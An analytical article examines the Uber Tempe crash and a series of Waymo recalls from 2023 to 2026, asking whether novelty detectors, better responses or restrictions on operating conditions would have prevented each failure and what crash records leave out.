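The recorded speeds allow a rough estimate of how these choices affected the crash. At 2.6 seconds before impact, the car was about 50 metres from the collision point. Stopping within Uber's limits would have taken about 42 metres, so a correct prediction at that moment could have prevented the crash. At 1.2 seconds, only 22 metres remained, and stopping within the limits would have taken about 40. But police determined that the car could brake at an average of 0.92 g on that road, which would have stopped it in about 21 metres. Brakes take a moment to reach full force,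 so the car might still have hit her, but much more slowly than at the recorded 39 mph.

Uber's modified Volvo came with its own emergency braking, which was inactive whenever Uber's system was driving. The two companies considered the systems incompatible, partly because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement. Its system avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed ideal sensors in the simulation, so these results are probably optimistic.

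The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. She had been streaming a television show on her phone and had spent about a third of the driving time looking down. The NTSB also criticised Uber's risk assessment and its supervision of operators. After the crash, Uber changed the software so that it kept an object's tracking history when its classification changed and could brake hard to reduce the severity of a collision.

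A runtime monitor might have used the changes of class as a warning, since several had occurred by 2.7 seconds before impact. But if harmless objects also changed class regularly, a monitor that braked each time would have caused the false alarms that Uber was trying to avoid. Uber's test cars had already driven this route about 50,000 times, so the company had plenty of recordings on which to measure how often harmless objects changed class.

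### A towed pickup, a pole and some chains

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, filed eight recalls between February 2024 and November 2026. It owns all the affected cars and can update their software remotely, so a recall doesn't have to take them off the road. Several filings describe faults that Waymo had already fixed. US law requires a manufacturer to report a safety defect even after fixing it, according to NBC Washington's *Waymo issues recall for 1,200 driverless vehicles over minor crashes*.

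The filings are Waymo's own accounts. The field for the cause of the defect is empty in all six that it submitted up to June 2026, although some of the descriptions give a cause.

The earliest, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), covers 444 vehicles and followed two collisions in Phoenix on 11 December 2023. A tow truck in the centre turn lane was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle, with the pickup sticking out into the next lane. A Waymo car approached from behind and hit the pickup at a low relative speed. The tow truck kept going, and a few minutes later another Waymo car hit the same pickup. Nobody was hurt. Waymo (2024) says its software predicted the motion of the two towed-together vehicles incorrectly because of the persistent mismatch in their orientation.

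Tow trucks and pickups are both familiar, but a pickup rarely travels backwards and at an angle. A forecasting detector might have flagged this, because the pickup would have repeatedly appeared away from its predicted position. Waymo called the configuration exceptionally rare, and it probably is, but all the cars ran similar software, so after one failed, the next to encounter the same pickup was likely to fail too.

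In May 2024, a Waymo car that was pulling over in a Phoenix alley hit a wooden utility pole. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), which covers 672 vehicles, such a collision required four conditions:

- The pole stood within the road, and the map showed no hard edge between it and the drivable surface.
- The perception system gave the pole a low "damage score".
- The pole was in the car's intended path.
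- There was nothing else nearby that the car would avoid.

The filing does not define the damage score, which presumably estimates how much harm a collision would do. A car needs such an estimate to drive over a leaf but steer around a brick. The perception system detected the pole but rated it nearly harmless. A novelty detector might not have helped, since a utility pole is an ordinary object.

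Waymo recalled 1,212 vehicles in May 2025 after collisions with chains, gates and similar barriers. NHTSA had cited seven such collisions, and Waymo told the agency about nine more. None caused an injury. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), Waymo attributes the collisions to how the system detected the object or how it responded, but does not say how many fell into each group. Thin chains, like distant objects, are hard to detect in a lidar scan because few laser pulses hit them.

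### School buses

US drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing or its stop arm extended. Waymo's cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. In August 2025, Waymo released software with a new way of predicting what other road users would do. With these predictions, the software sometimes determined that a Waymo car waiting for a school bus was blocking the bus, and the car drove on while the bus's lights were still flashing. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) covers the 3,067 vehicles that received this software.

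The fault came from an update to one part of the system that changed the effect of another. The feature was older than the defect, and nothing on the road was new. An anomaly detector trained on camera images would have had nothing unusual to detect, because a stopped school bus looks the same before and after a software update.

Waymo identified the first known case on 22 September 2025 through its own fleet monitoring. It installed a fix between 5 and 17 November and decided on a recall in December. The company knew of 12 traffic citations for this behaviour and no collisions.

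NHTSA had meanwhile opened an investigation after a media report. Its letter to Waymo describes an incident in which a car approached a stopped bus from a side street and passed in front of it. The school district in Austin, Texas, listed 19 violations. BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* reports that at least five of these came after Waymo had told the district about a fix. In one case, a car passed a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* quotes the district's conclusion that the updates were "clearly not working as intended". Waymo did not finish installing the fix until 17 November, so some of the cars involved in the later violations may not have had it yet.

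On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 vehicles to investigate whether a recall had fixed the defect. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, the agency said that most of the reported incidents happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo said the fix was fully in place.

This shows that the violations continued, but the fix may still have reduced them. The defective software was in wide use for about two months before the fix, and almost twelve months passed between the fix and the query. If the fix had prevented three quarters of the incidents each month, 60% of the total would still have come after it. To measure the effect, NHTSA would need to know how many stopped school buses the cars met in each period and whether the later violations had the same cause, since a car can fail to stop for a bus for other reasons.

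### A flooded road in San Antonio

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car reached a flooded section of a San Antonio road with a 40 mph speed limit. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo states that the car detected "potentially untraversable flood water" and continued at reduced speed. Engadget's *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways* reports that the water swept the car away. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles.

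Here the perception system signalled a danger in time for the car to slow down, which many novelty detectors only aim to do. But the response was too weak. Slowing down is sensible for a puddle but does little good in water deep enough to carry the car away.

Whether a car should stop depends on the probability of deep water and on how bad each error would be. Suppose driving into a flood is 1,000 times as bad as stopping for a harmless puddle. The car should then stop whenever the probability of a flood is above 0.1%, even though stops near that threshold will nearly always be unnecessary. The threshold should be higher on a fast road, where other drivers might hit a stopped car. The filing does not give the probability that Waymo's system assigned to the danger, or the threshold for stopping.

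Waymo's interim remedy, introduced the same day, was to keep its cars away from fast roads at times and places with a higher risk of flooding. In May 2026 it was still developing a final remedy, and NHTSA told it by letter to describe that remedy in an amended filing.

### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo's June 2026 recall for freeway construction zones covered 3,871 vehicles. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists 13 events. In Phoenix, one car on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past ramp closure signs and entered planned construction zones. In the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May, seven cars drove between cones into lanes under construction.

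Waymo says the system did not always recognise construction zones and sometimes gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. These two causes may have occurred together. A car may therefore have entered a closed lane because the software treated something else as more dangerous. In CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*, a passenger in one of the May incidents describes construction signs, lights and distant police, and says the car sped up.

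After the Phoenix events, Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved the fleet's awareness of closures. It restricted freeway driving again after the events of 18 May, and NHTSA listed this as the interim remedy. On 16 June, Waymo began installing software that recognised construction zones better, gave them higher priority and slowed the car if it might be inside one. It also made it easier for remote staff to help a car that had entered a zone. Waymo began to resume freeway driving on 25 June.

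The problem returned in the autumn. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, none of which caused a collision or injury. *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, in the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong, adds that the system had not correctly recognised lanes closed by cones, patrol vehicles or construction vehicles. The last three incidents happened even though Waymo had narrowed the cars' operating conditions on 6 November.

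A day later, a Waymo car tried to overtake police vehicles that were deliberately slowing the traffic behind them, and briefly drove onto the shoulder. California then barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, calling their operation there "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo soon withdrew from freeways in the rest of the country. On 19 November it filed the new recall of 4,488 vehicles, and it was still working on a permanent remedy.

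### A police officer hidden from view

Waymo filed another recall on the same day, also for 4,488 vehicles, over a collision on 8 May 2026 at an intersection where police were directing traffic by hand. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* reports that a Waymo car stopped when an officer signalled it to, and crossing traffic then briefly hid the officer. The intersection looked clear, and the car moved off and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction.

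According to Tiền Phong, Waymo found that its system did not reliably retain an officer's command while the officer was out of sight. The company knew of no other collision with this cause. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that Waymo finished updating the software on 6 November, six months after the crash.

In both this crash and the one in Tempe eight years earlier, the system lost information about the recent past. Uber's system stopped using a pedestrian's earlier positions when her class changed, and Waymo's stopped applying a command when it could no longer detect the officer. A detector that scores single frames is poorly suited to catching this kind of error, because an empty intersection looks normal and the danger was apparent only from what had happened a few seconds earlier.

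### Novelty, arrangement and response

These cases can be sorted by whether the system encountered a category it had not been trained on, encountered familiar things in an unusual arrangement, or detected the situation correctly but responded badly. This classification does not come from the filings, and some of the assignments are debatable.

| Case | Most plausible reading | Reason |
|---|---|---|
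| Tempe, 2018 | Unusual arrangement, then wrong response | A person with a bicycle away from a crosswalk; delayed braking |
| Towed pickup, 2023 | Unusual arrangement | An ordinary pickup moving backwards at an angle |
| Utility pole, 2024 | Wrong response | Detected, but rated as nearly harmless |
| Chains and gates, 2022–2024 | Unclear | Waymo mentions both detection and response |
| School buses, 2025 | Wrong response | The car stopped correctly, then drove on |
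| Flooded road, April 2026 | Wrong response | The car detected the danger but only slowed |
| Hand signals, May 2026 | Wrong response | The car obeyed, but the command lapsed |
| Construction zones, April–May 2026 | Unusual arrangement and wrong response | Unrecognised closures; wrong priorities |
| Closed lanes, October–November 2026 | Mainly unusual arrangement | Cones and patrol vehicles in changing layouts |

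None of the nine records in the table clearly involves an unseen category. The chains come closest, but chains can be hard to detect even when the training data contain many. An unfamiliar object such as a OneWheel or a kangaroo could still cause a crash. The table does not show that unknown objects are rare, because the records leave out those that the cars avoided without identifying them.

The sorting also depends on what counts as the label, as it did for the traffic light on the lorry. A closed lane contains only familiar things if the system has to identify cones, but a system that has to decide whether the lane is open may have to interpret a layout it has not seen before. Recognition and response are then harder to tell apart. The distinction is fairly clear for the school buses, the pole and the flood, and even a perfect detector of new objects would not have prevented those failures.

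### Updates, restrictions and withdrawal

A software update can reach a whole fleet quickly. Waymo updated the 672 cars in the pole recall within six days. But engineers have to understand a fault before they can fix it, and the update changes a system that has already been tested. An update can also spread new faults quickly. A routine update introduced the school-bus defect.

Restricting a car's operating conditions takes less understanding of a hazard than making the car handle it. On the day of the San Antonio flood, Waymo did not yet have a way for its cars to handle deep water, but it could still use weather controls and maps to keep them off certain roads. In effect, it made the operational design domain smaller. This method works only if someone can identify the dangerous condition in advance. Weather forecasts give some warning of floods and road authorities publish planned closures,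 but there is no advance notice when a police officer starts slowing traffic.

Withdrawing the cars from freeways avoids this difficulty. The map shows which roads are freeways, so a car can obey the restriction without recognising a closure. The restriction makes the service less useful, and it may shift some risk to other roads, because taxis that avoid freeways spend longer on streets with pedestrians and cyclists.

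Waymo took steps to address closed lanes in April, in May and June, and again on 6 November, and more incidents followed each time. The listed incidents came at a similar rate before and after the June software, with 13 in the 38 days to 18 May and 11 in the 40 days to 9 November. The repairs may not have worked, but the fleet was also growing, and Waymo had restricted freeway driving for part of the spring. Without the number of freeway miles driven or closures encountered in each period, we can't tell from these counts whether the risk per closure fell.

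The incidents also came in groups, with five cars on one day in Phoenix, seven in the Bay Area and three on 9 November. If several cars drove into the same closure, the 24 incidents may represent far fewer distinct situations. Engineers learn less about how to fix the problem from repeated recordings of one layout than from recordings of different layouts. The operator can prevent such repeats without new perception software by sending all the other cars around a closed lane after one car enters it.

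The variety of lane closures is the larger difficulty. Crews may use signs, cones, parked lorries or moving police cars, in many layouts. Suppose there are 1,000 equally common variations, and engineers repair the system for 24 of them. If each repair works only for its own variation, 97.6% of the original risk remains. If each also covers 20 similar variations, the repairs could remove up to half of the risk. Case-by-case repair is therefore useful only to the extent that each repair generalises, and the return of closed-lane incidents suggests that the earlier repairs did not generalise far enough. A rule that slowed the car whenever the system could not reliably tell whether a lane was open would cover more variations, but it would also cause more unnecessary slowing.

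### The crash record and its gaps

Waymo argues that its cars are much safer than human drivers, and its published figures have improved slightly over the period of these recalls. BGR's article on the December 2025 recall cites Waymo's claim of 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries. In June 2026, Engadget reported the claim as 92% fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse, and 92% fewer crashes with pedestrians. By November, according to Rivers, Waymo claimed 95% fewer serious crashes.

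An estimated 95% reduction in serious crashes is uncertain because such crashes are rare. If Waymo's cars had five over a distance in which human drivers would be expected to have 100, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 88% to 98%, allowing for chance alone. The estimate also depends on choosing human drivers who cover similar roads in similar conditions. Even an 88% reduction would be a large improvement, and nothing in the recalls contradicts it.

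A hazard can prompt a recall without appearing in the crash record. Waymo reported no collisions in the 11 closed-lane incidents of October and November 2026, and its school-bus filing lists none. A car that passes a stopped bus or drives through a construction zone without hitting anyone adds miles to the record but no crashes. The record is therefore good evidence of average safety over the miles already driven, but weaker evidence about a rare hazard that has not yet caused an injury.

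A crash can also happen when a car responds well. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car struck a nine-year-old child near a school in Santa Monica, California. The NTSB is investigating and has established that the child was crossing the street in a school zone, away from an intersection. Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Over A Dangerous Driving Glitch* (2026) reports Waymo's account that the child ran out from behind a double-parked SUV, and that the car detected the child immediately and braked from 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. If that is right, the system may have performed better than an attentive human driver, as the company claims. Investigators will still have to establish whether 17 mph was a suitable speed for that street at that hour.

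Near misses are mostly absent from public records because when a pedestrian jumps out of a car's way, there is no crash to report. The public learned of many school-bus violations because passing a stopped school bus is illegal and cameras on buses and streets recorded it. Few other near misses are both illegal and recorded.

Accident and recall records also omit the unfamiliar situations that vehicles handled correctly. Suppose one company's cars meet 1,000 unfamiliar situations and mishandle nine, while another's meet 20 and mishandle nine. If each failure leads to a recall, the two companies' records look the same, although their failure rates are 0.9% and 45%. To distinguish them, regulators would need to know how many unfamiliar situations each fleet met, which would require a definition of "unfamiliar".

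The records also contain little about internal monitors. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026) reproduces part of a crash report that Waymo sent to the regulator in May 2026. It lists the weather, the type of road and the damage, and records that the car was within its operational design domain. These fields do not show whether the car's software classified the scene as unusual. Investigators of the Tempe crash could answer such questions because Uber gave the NTSB the car's internal data. The flood filing states that the car detected the water, but not how confident the system was or whether it asked a person for help.

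Comparisons between companies are unreliable for similar reasons. The number of vehicles in a recall mainly reflects the size of the fleet, since Waymo lists 100% of the affected cars as defective each time. A fleet ten times larger will also meet a rare situation about ten times as often if each car drives as far as before. BGR mentions 58 incident reports that led NHTSA to investigate Tesla's driving software, but comparing these with Waymo's 19 listed bus violations in Austin would mean little, because they are different kinds of event and neither count is given with the miles driven. A company that searches its recordings carefully and reports what it finds may also have more recalls than one that does not look.
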